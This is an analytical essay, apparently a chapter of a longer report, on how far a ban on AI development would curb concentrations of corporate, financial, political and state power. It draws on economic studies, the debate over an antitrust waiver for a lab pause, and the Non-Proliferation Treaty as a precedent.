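Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the world's largest companies well before they had advanced AI to sell, and the Saudi royal family had ruled for most of a century before anyone trained a large language model. Hierarchies like these have causes older than AI. Large firms have lower costs, fortunes grow and pass to heirs, money buys political influence, rulers command soldiers, and even democratic organisations tend to come under the control of a few people. A ban on AI would remove none of these causes, but it could strengthen or weaken some of them.

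### Why large firms get larger

A firm has economies of scale if its cost per unit falls as it produces more. Suppose a program for running warehouses costs $100 million to write and saves $1 on every parcel. A retailer that ships a billion parcels a year recovers the money in about five weeks, while one that ships 50 million needs two years and may reasonably decide not to write the program. The larger retailer can then undercut the smaller one, win some of its customers and spread the cost of the next program over even more parcels.

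Network effects occur when a company's existing customers attract more customers. Sellers list their goods on the online marketplace that has the most buyers, and buyers go where they find the most sellers. A new marketplace with a better website and lower fees has little to offer either group until the other joins.

American business has been concentrating in larger firms for at least a century. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 to estimate how much the largest corporations held. Between 1931 and 2018, the share of all corporate assets held by the top 1 per cent of corporations rose from 70 to 97 per cent, and the share held by the top 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. The top 1 per cent's share of sales rose from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018.

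| Average share of assets held by the top 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

In manufacturing, most of the rise in concentration came before the 1970s, while in trade and services most of it came afterwards. This makes it hard to attribute the rise to any one recent event. Globalisation and lax antitrust enforcement since the 1980s both came too late to explain most of the rise in manufacturing.

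However, these figures are weaker evidence about power than they seem. The number of American corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 per cent grew from about 4,600 companies to 58,000. Kwon and colleagues found a similar trend when they tracked a fixed number of businesses, the largest 5,000, so the growing number of companies does not explain the rise in concentration. But 5,000 companies are still many separate decision-makers. Also, when a national chain opens in a town with one shop, the country's retail trade becomes more concentrated, but the town's shoppers have more choice.

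Kwon and colleagues explicitly make no claim about market power. Profits as a share of sales did not follow the same upward path, as one would expect if large firms had steadily gained the ability to dictate prices. Employment concentration rose much less than asset concentration. The top 1 per cent of employers had 55 per cent of jobs in 1979 and about 60 per cent in the 2010s. The study establishes that very large organisations now do most of the producing, which is very different from a few people deciding outcomes for everyone.

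Under a ban on AI development, firms would keep their existing warehouses, customers and sellers. The ban would stop large firms from gaining another expensive asset whose cost they can spread over a huge volume of sales. But it might also protect them from smaller competitors. If a future AI could write the warehouse program for $1 million, the small retailer would recover the cost in about a week, and most of its disadvantage would disappear. An AI shopping assistant that searched every website equally well would weaken the marketplace's network effects, since buyers would no longer need all the sellers in one place. Existing AI can do some of this. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and the answer probably differs between industries.

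### Leading firms and workers' share of income

The growth of large firms may also have reduced the share of income that goes to workers. The reason is different from the one in the earlier model of advanced AI, in which machines replace people. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, start from a simple relation for each firm:

*labour's share = α ÷ m*

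Here *α* is the share that workers would receive if the firm sold at cost, and *m* is the markup, the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. Two firms might both have *α* = 0.7. One sells at cost and pays 70 per cent of its value added to workers. The other is more efficient, charges 1.4 times its cost and pays 50 per cent. If each produces half of the industry's value added, workers get 60 per cent overall. If the efficient firm grows to produce 80 per cent of the value added, workers get 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50, or 54 per cent, even though neither firm has cut the share it pays workers or replaced anyone with a machine.

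To test this, Autor and colleagues used the American Economic Census to follow firms in 676 industries from 1982 to 2012. The average share of sales held by an industry's four largest firms rose in all six sectors they examined, by about 1 percentage point every five years in manufacturing and 2.3 points in retail. Labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. This happened largely because business moved towards firms with low labour shares, and much less because labour's share changed at the typical firm.

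Comparisons between industries cannot prove that leading firms caused the decline in labor's share of income. Other economists blame cheaper equipment, trade with China, weaker unions or lax antitrust enforcement. Autor and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter, but they doubt that lax enforcement is the main cause, because Europe shows similar trends despite tougher regulators, and because the industries that became more concentrated also became more productive.

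They also report that the largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than 9 by 2012, which counts against the idea that a few companies are taking over the whole economy. Amazon is an exception, having come to dominate several industries. An industry can also stay concentrated without any firm being entrenched, because one dominant firm can replace another.

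Labour's share of output has continued to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947, though other definitions give higher figures. AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the share had already dropped in the 2000s, according to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026).

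Part of the decline in labor's share of income may also come from how income is reported. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared explains that economists Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to business owners who, for tax reasons, report earnings from their own work as profit. A doctor who owns her practice, for example, doesn't lose bargaining power by reporting her earnings this way.

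A ban on AI would not stop customers from moving to more efficient firms, so this part of the decline would probably continue. It might be slower if AI would otherwise have widened the gap between the best firms and the rest.

### Fortunes that grow faster than the economy

Wealth becomes more concentrated when large fortunes grow faster than everything else. Law & Liberty's *The Rich You Will Always Have With You* summarises Piketty as arguing that inequality keeps rising as long as the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. The relevant return is what remains after the owners pay their taxes and living expenses. If a family earns 5 per cent a year after tax and spends 1 per cent, its fortune grows by 4 per cent a year. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, then after thirty years the fortune is 3.2 times as large and the economy 1.8 times as large, so the fortune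 has grown by almost 80 per cent relative to the economy.

Inheritance passes wealth to people who did nothing to earn it, but it also divides that wealth among them. With two heirs and no estate tax, each would start with slightly less, relative to the size of the economy, than the parents had started with thirty years earlier. Whether dynasties last therefore depends a lot on how many children they have, whom those children marry and how heavily the state taxes estates.

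According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the world's population owns three quarters of its wealth, and the poorest half owns 2 per cent. The share held by the richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, has risen from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to more than 6 per cent now. The wealth of billionaires and of people with more than $100 million has grown by about 8 per cent a year since the 1990s, nearly twice the rate for the bottom half.

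The families in the top group change over time, as founders of new companies enter and some old fortunes drop out. The group's wealth can therefore grow by 8 per cent a year even if the typical inherited fortune grows much more slowly. The latest figures also partly reflect AI, since some of the recent gains at the top come from shares in companies that sell AI or the chips for it.

A ban would not change inheritance law or confiscate existing fortunes. It would prevent the fortunes that new AI systems would have created, and shares priced in expectation of those systems would presumably fall, reducing the wealth of some of the richest people alive. The effect on older fortunes is harder to predict. Piketty argues that wealth concentrates when returns on capital exceed economic growth. AI might raise returns more than growth, in which case a ban would narrow that gap. But if a ban mainly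 slowed growth while landlords and established companies kept earning what they earn now, it would widen the gap.

### Buying political influence

Rich people can protect their position by funding candidates, hiring lobbyists, buying newspapers and threatening to invest elsewhere. If this gets them lower taxes or weaker competition, they have more to spend the next time.

The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest 10 per cent of citizens in France and South Korea provide most political donations. It also finds that effective income tax rates rise with income for most people but fall sharply for centi-millionaires and billionaires. These findings are consistent with the idea that wealth brings political influence, which then protects wealth, but they don't prove it. The richest tenth in France is about five million adults, who disagree on many issues. Billionaires may pay low rates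 mainly because most of their gains come from shares they haven't sold, which income taxes usually don't cover, whether or not anyone lobbied for this.

A ban would prevent additional fortunes from being made in AI, but fortunes from property, finance and oil would buy as much political influence as before. AI companies might well spend more on politics at first to try to get the ban repealed.

### Command of armed force

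A ruler with an obedient army can override wealth, votes and court judgments. He needs people to carry out his orders, but they do not have to like him. An officer who disapproves of an order may still obey because he expects his colleagues to obey, and refusing alone would land him in prison. If every officer reasons this way, even an army full of reluctant officers will obey. Coup plotters exploit the same reasoning. They seize a few buildings in the capital and announce that they have won, hoping that the rest of the army will believe it and obey them.

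This gives rulers a strong reason to stop people from finding out how many others disagree. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that media censorship is the most common method rulers use in countries that are becoming less democratic. The report is published by V-Dem, a research project in which thousands of scholars and other experts rate each country's political institutions. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. The number of closed autocracies, the most repressive category, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

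The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1. If every country counts equally, the world average peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10 per cent, back to its 1995 level. The average weighted by population peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has fallen by 30 per cent, back to its 1978 level. Falling scores in India and the United States explain much of the difference. The population-weighted average is more useful for judging how many people live under concentrated power, but it depends heavily on how V-Dem's experts rate a few countries.

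Allowing for borderline cases, Nord and colleagues think there could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators than expert ratings, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic when rating countries. This is a reason for caution about small changes in the index, but more pessimistic ratings would not account for the recent coups in the Sahel.

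Democracy began to decline two decades before advanced AI, by V-Dem's population-weighted measure. Some governments used facial recognition and automated censorship during the 2010s, so the later part of the record involves some AI, but most of what the report describes needs only police, prisons and a compliant legislature. A ban on AI development would leave the ruler all of these. It would, however, keep him dependent on human officers, who might one day discover that most of their colleagues also want to refuse his orders.

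### Why a few people end up running most organisations

Power also becomes concentrated in organisations whose members firmly oppose this. The sociologist Robert Michels studied the German Social Democrats, a socialist party committed to equality, and concluded in *Political Parties* (1911) that a small group always ends up in charge. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

His reasoning starts with the size of organisations. Thousands of members cannot negotiate with an employer or draft a budget together, so they choose some people to do it. These people learn how the organisation works, get to know one another and control its funds, staff and newspaper. Ordinary members have jobs and families, and most are glad to leave the work to others. After a few years the leaders are better qualified than any challenger, and they also depend on their posts. A party official who used to be a factory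 worker does not want to go back to the factory. Leaders then become cautious and put the survival of the organisation, and their own position in it, ahead of its original aims.

One counterexample is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes how two permanent parties competed for the union's leadership and members regularly voted incumbents out. Printers worked odd hours and socialised with one another, so they could discuss union politics without relying on the leaders for information. The local branches were strong. Printers also earned nearly as much as union officers, so an officer who lost an election could return to printing without losing much income.

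These conditions are unusual, and the union's case is better evidence that Michels's law has exceptions than that it is false. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill examined 683 wikis and found that control became more concentrated as the communities grew. Online communities had seemed like good candidates for more exceptions because communicating online is easy and nearly free.

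Michels's process requires almost no technology, so a ban on AI would not remove it. A ban could still have a small effect, because AI could help either ordinary members or leaders. An AI assistant could read 400 pages of accounts for a member and point out odd payments, which would reduce the leaders' advantage in knowledge. Leaders could also use AI to do the work of their staff and branch secretaries, and would then have fewer people to persuade. Current systems can already do a fair amount of both.

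### What has reduced inequality in the past

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that, over thousands of years, only four kinds of violent event have significantly reduced economic inequality: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states and catastrophic plagues.

Mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague each reduce the advantages of the rich in a different way. Mass warfare leads governments to tax large fortunes heavily, and bombs destroy factories. Revolutionaries seize property. When a state collapses, the people who profited from it have the most to lose. A plague kills workers but leaves the land intact, so the survivors can demand higher wages. In the conversation recorded in Oxfam's *The Great Leveller*, Scheidel describes the six or seven decades after 1914 as a time of some of the most intense levelling in recorded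 history, both in rich economies and under communism.

Critics object mainly to Scheidel's claim that no peaceful method reduces inequality. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, valued Scheidel's contribution but hoped it would lead scholars to study peaceful paths to levelling. There is now decent evidence that peaceful levelling is possible, at least for incomes. The World Inequality Lab estimates that taxes and transfers reduce income gaps by more than 30 per cent in Europe and in North America and Oceania, and that redistribution in Latin America since the 1990s has narrowed gaps considerably. Scheidel could answer that many of the European programmes grew out of the world wars, and that welfare states have softened inequality without reversing the growth of large fortunes. Both answers have some merit, but the Latin American reforms are harder for him to explain because no great war or plague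 preceded them.

Scheidel writes about inequality of income and wealth, but the violent levelling of wealth has often concentrated power. The Bolsheviks wiped out Russia's great fortunes and created a state in which a few men decided nearly everything. So even if Scheidel is right about wealth, people who want power more widely spread can take little hope from his history.

Existing inequality is a weak argument against a ban, because supporters need only claim that a ban would prevent further inequality.

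### What the older causes imply for a ban

American companies, the richest families and many autocrats were all gaining wealth or power before advanced AI existed. So power can become more concentrated without AI, and a ban would not be enough to stop it. AI could still add substantially to the concentration, so these earlier trends don't support the conclusion of some sceptics that it adds little.

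AI might add a great deal precisely because the older causes are already there. Suppose that over some period power becomes more concentrated by the following amounts, in invented points:

| | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the older causes | 0 | 5 |
| With the older causes | 10 | 30 |

The older causes alone add 10 points and AI alone adds 5, but together they add 30, perhaps because rich companies can afford the best AI and use it to get richer. A ban on AI would then prevent 20 of the 30 points, and removing the older causes would prevent 25. These figures total more than 30 because either measure would eliminate the 15 points that exist only when AI and the older causes are both present. It therefore makes no sense to assign AI a share of the concentration and assume that a ban would remove exactly that share. If AI instead helped small firms and ordinary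 members more than those at the top, the bottom right figure might be below 10, and a ban would then increase concentration.

The older causes may also weaken. Companies grew for a hundred years by different methods. Manufacturers grew with mass production, and retailers later grew with computers and software that tracked their stock. If each wave of concentration needed a new technology, the next wave may need AI, and a ban could slow a trend that looks as if it would continue without AI. Some of these trends also have little room left to continue. A group of companies that already owns 97 per cent of all assets can gain at most 3 percentage points more. Kwon and colleagues say it is "not obvious" whether concentration will keep rising.

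### An oil monarchy under a ban

Saudi Arabia is a hard case for the view that a ban on AI would disperse power, because almost all the causes of hierarchy that predate AI are present there. Nord and colleagues place it among the least democratic countries in the world. Oil has long supplied most of the government's revenue, so the royal family needs relatively little tax from its subjects. The throne passes within the family, and the state has kept a National Guard separate from the regular army so that each force can check the other.

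The Saudi monarchy has used these resources without advanced AI. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of new spending, including on housing and public-sector pay. In November 2017 the authorities detained dozens of princes, ministers and businessmen, and King Salman dismissed the prince who commanded the National Guard. The dismissal left Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in control of all the main armed forces.

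If Saudi Arabia obeyed a worldwide ban on AI development, the royal family would still have the country's oil, its claim to the throne, the prisons and the surveillance software that the police already have. The ban would not immediately give Saudi citizens any more say over their government.

The ban would make a difference later, by keeping the crown prince dependent on guards, informants and clerks whom he might otherwise replace with machines. His government can already do without most of its citizens' taxes. If it could also do without their service, it would be free of one of the few remaining limits on its power.

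A ban would also affect the Saudi monarchy's income. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in 2025, partly to prepare for lower oil revenue. If AI would otherwise have become a second source of income that needed few workers, a ban would leave the monarchy more exposed to a fall in the oil price, and it might then have to tax its citizens and listen to them more. But better AI might also have sped up research on batteries and solar power, in which case a ban would prolong the world's demand for oil and the monarchy's income from it. Nobody can say with confidence which effect would be larger.

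## What a halt leaves in place: systems in use and the companies and states that lead

Nearly all current proposals for a ban restrict the development of AI, not its use, so the Saudi police could keep their surveillance software. The companies and states that lead in AI would also keep their models, chips and data, and they might keep their lead.

### Why existing AI would stay on

Legislators have practical reasons for leaving current AI alone. Banks, hospitals and ministries use it and would fight harder to keep it than to get a model nobody has built yet. People who fear losing control of AI mostly fear future systems, so they have little to gain from switching off today's. Some AI also cannot be recalled, because several developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines.

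At first, a ban on development might increase the use of existing AI, because companies could run existing models on many of the chips they now use to train new ones. A company that splits its chips equally between training and running models could run twice as many copies of its current model once the ban stopped it from training.

This advantage would fade because nobody could fine-tune a covered system under Sanders and Casar's pause. The system's knowledge would go out of date, and its owner could not train away newly discovered flaws. A bank might put up with that for two years but probably not for ten. Meanwhile, the owner would keep collecting records of how customers use the model, which would be valuable training data if the pause ended.

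### Facial recognition and unrest in China

How much power a ban would leave in place depends on what existing AI does. Some of the most careful evidence is about facial recognition, an older technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

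When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter.

Unrest and purchases could have had a common cause, such as a booming local economy. To address this, Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. This estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

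The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually favours unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI. AI contracts with other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no such effect, which suggests that the difference came from policing rather than the prefecture's general prosperity. Agencies that bought more facial recognition also later hired fewer police, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks, a modest example of a government needing fewer people to keep order.

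The contracts also improved the technology. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software, some of it for commercial customers, and it became about three times as likely to start exporting.

The study relies on news reports, which miss some unrest, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have mostly tolerated reports of local incidents. A lack of unrest may also mean that people are afraid rather than content. Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

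Most proposed bans would not affect facial-recognition systems, because they are not superintelligent and training one takes far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Chinese police could keep the systems they have and go on buying better ones even if their government signed and obeyed a treaty against superintelligence.

### Large firms and newer systems

AI from the same period seems to have helped large companies most. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists American firms employed in the 2010s. Firms that invested one standard deviation more in these specialists increased their sales by about a fifth more over eight years, mainly because they introduced more products. The gains went mostly to firms that were already large, and industries that invested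 more in AI became more concentrated.

A firm that expects to grow may hire more specialists, so the growth could partly explain the hiring. Babina and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing firms that had long recruited from universities strong in AI with firms that had not. A bigger problem for applying the result today is that firms in the 2010s needed their own experts and data to use AI. A small firm can now rent a capable model for a few dollars, which might help it catch up, though a large firm can rent thousands of copies.

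There is much less systematic evidence about current systems. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. These requests show that officials want such tools, but not that the tools work.

The evidence on hacking is stronger. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a handful of decisions. Anthropic was describing its own product and could not see everything the hackers did, but if the estimate is roughly right, a few operators could do what had previously taken a large team. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*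 reports that Chinese hackers have since used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, against Taiwanese government websites. They would still have that model under a ban on development.

So far, the evidence that existing AI concentrates power is weaker for jobs and wages than for surveillance and hacking. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. Today's agents can carry out much longer tasks, so this result may already be out of date.

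### How a freeze could protect the leaders

A restriction on AI could protect leading developers by imposing costs that only large companies can easily bear, stopping newcomers from building something better, or letting rivals coordinate.

Compliance costs matter most when a rule reaches small developers. The threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill is fairly low. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the twelve-day run on 10,000 chips that reaches it would cost about $7 million, or perhaps $17 million at the efficiency that real training runs achieve. If federal approval cost another $20 million once the pause ended, it would more than double the price of that run but add only 1 per cent to the price of a $2 billion run.

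But this argument works better against licensing than against a ban, because a start-up can refrain from training a model as easily as a large company can. A ban still takes away the start-up's chance to displace the large company.

How much this protects the leader depends on the type of restriction. Suppose a new generation of models takes nine months to build and one company is a full generation behind the leader.

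| Restriction | How far behind the follower is |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| Both wait 3 extra months per generation | 12 months |
| Only the leader waits 3 extra months | Level after three generations |
| Nobody may train a new model | One generation, for as long as the rule lasts |
| Nobody may exceed a fixed capability | Level once both reach the limit |

A complete freeze keeps companies in their current order, but a limit on capability lets followers catch up. A ban only on superintelligence would therefore tend to narrow the gap between developers, provided that the leader stopped at the limit. Sanders and Casar's pause would prevent followers from catching up by training a large model, because the rule applies to them too.

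A speed limit on all frontier developers keeps the follower one generation behind and makes each generation last longer. It could still help the follower if the leader's advantage comes from using its best model for research, because longer waits between generations would slow the feedback that makes the lead grow.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers a partial test of whether regulation favours large companies. It restricts how firms process personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of their global revenue. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside companies, or vendors, each site used to sell advertising, count visitors or host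 content.

One week after enforcement began, the average site was using about 15 per cent fewer vendors. Sites tended to keep the largest ones, so the Herfindahl index, which measures market concentration, rose from 146 to 171 for the whole market and from 348 to 436 in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

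Most of the increase did not last. After 27 weeks the index for the whole market was back at 146, though advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before the law. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures because the industry was changing anyway. Regulators also issued no fines in this market until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to bring back their old vendors.

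The study supports the idea that firms under legal pressure turn to the biggest supplier. It does not show that Google could charge more, since Johnson and colleagues measured market shares, not prices. It also does not show that concentration after an AI ban would be temporary. Websites could return to small vendors because those vendors were still in business and could still improve their products. If a freeze kept a start-up from training a model for three years, the start-up might close, and its customers could not return to it.

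### Rivals that agree to slow down

Companies could also agree to slow down, but this is risky under American antitrust law because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide markets as automatically illegal, but usually judge other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. It describes a pause agreed among laboratories as a hard case. Such a pause might prevent an accident, but it also resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output. If four companies all postpone next year's model, each saves the cost of training it and can keep charging for this year's model without worrying that one of the others will release something better.

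A safety motive might not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an industry could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and that this argument should be made to Congress. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

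In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on their pace. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October, the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

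Some critics think companies don't need an antitrust waiver. Antitrust experts told The Indian Express that existing law allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and several pointed to official guidance that permits companies to share information about cybersecurity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks without a waiver. But sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing on when each company may release its next product.

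About a week after Amodei's request, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because rivals may lawfully make similar decisions independently.

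The antitrust objection applies to private agreements but hardly at all to a ban that Congress enacts. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and American courts generally allow rivals to lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors. Concern about cartels is therefore a reason to prefer a legal ban to a voluntary slowdown.

### The charge against Anthropic

Critics of Amodei's proposals accuse him of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, described the waiver request as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that even the outside auditors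 in Amodei's plan would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Such ties don't show that any audit has been biased, but they are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose the auditors.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, warned in a November essay that capture might let companies continue dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams. They fear that the rules would restrain the leading companies too little, whereas Gomez fears that they would restrain everyone else too much. A rule could do both, for instance if the leading companies could easily pass its tests and nobody else could afford to take them.

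Amodei answered in November that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For example, Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

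Tech Trenches is less impressed by the delay to Anthropic's next training run, because nobody outside the company can check when the run was originally due to start. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence that investors did not think it would hurt the company, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Even if Amodei's examples are accurate, they don't fully answer the charge. A company that slows down alone loses ground, but it may lose nothing if its rivals must slow down too. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant to reassure other companies, but the statement is also close to what his critics say about him. This suggests that a legislator who wants to spread power should look more at how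 the rules would affect challengers than at whether Anthropic is sincere. It doesn't show that Amodei's proposals are bad for safety.

### What a ban would cost the leaders

Leading AI companies would have much more to lose from a strict ban than from a limit on the pace of development, because their investors are paying for future progress. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) and Hot Air both put its valuation at about $1.5 trillion. If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year, a company that never grows must earn $120 billion a year to be worth that much. Apple earned slightly less than that in its 2025 financial year. According to Karpf, Anthropic had only just had two profitable quarters in a row.

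Some of the growth that investors expect could come from selling today's models to more customers. But investors who pay a price this high are presumably counting on much better models, which a ban would forbid. A speed limit on development would only delay those models, and shareholders might lose nothing if it also kept competitors behind.

A ban could make a leading company more secure while making it much less valuable. For example, suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion a year and spends $30 billion running its models and $35 billion developing new ones. It loses $5 billion a year, but investors value it at $1.5 trillion because they expect rapid growth. A ban ends the development spending and turns the loss into a yearly profit of $30 billion. If investors then expect no growth and require a return of 8 per cent, the company is worth $375 billion. Its shares have lost three quarters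 of their value, but it is profitable for the first time and no longer at risk of a rival building a better model.

Under a halt, a leading AI company would have less money to spend on lobbying, and it would never own the system that could have replaced millions of workers. But its customers would find it harder to leave. How much harder depends on whether rivals can catch up. If the halt only limited capability, several companies and the publishers of open-weight models would eventually offer much the same product, and prices would fall towards the cost of running it. If nobody could train anything new, the company could keep its profit for years.

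A ban would also hurt some leaders less than others. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and could wait out a ban, whereas nearly everything Anthropic sells depends on its models. AI has allowed at least one newcomer, Anthropic, founded in 2021, to join the world's most valuable companies. A ban might push power back towards the companies that were dominant before Anthropic's rise.

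A freeze therefore does not always protect whoever is ahead. A speed limit could preserve both a leader's position and its share value. A strict ban would destroy much of that value, and it would preserve the leader's position only if it also stopped others from catching up.

### Nuclear states and everyone else

The closest precedent for freezing some countries' lead over others is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities.

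In return, the other members got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment, in Article VI, that all parties would negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline and no penalty. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but it cannot make them do so.

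The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have their weapons more than half a century after it came into force in 1970. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads that year and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to around 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow negotiated cuts between themselves. The last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026, and China is building more warheads. States without the bomb lost their main bargaining power in 1995, when members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and it could no longer be allowed to lapse. In 2017 many of these states backed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

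The Washington Free Beacon argues instead that the treaty failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It counts four more nuclear states since the treaty: India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The count is a little unfair, since Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea did join and then left. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. The Free Beacon gives most of the credit to American promises to defend allies, not to the treaty. Both probably helped, but their effects are hard to separate because many of the states that gave up nuclear ambitions had both signed the treaty and received American protection.

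The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept most countries from getting nuclear weapons and let the countries that already had them keep them, as one would expect if freezes protect whoever is ahead. Indian officials called this "nuclear apartheid", and India tested weapons in 1998 partly because it refused to accept a permanently lower rank. Yet spreading nuclear weapons to twenty more governments would have been a very dangerous way to distribute power. People who want fewer wars and people who want more equality between states can reasonably judge the treaty differently.

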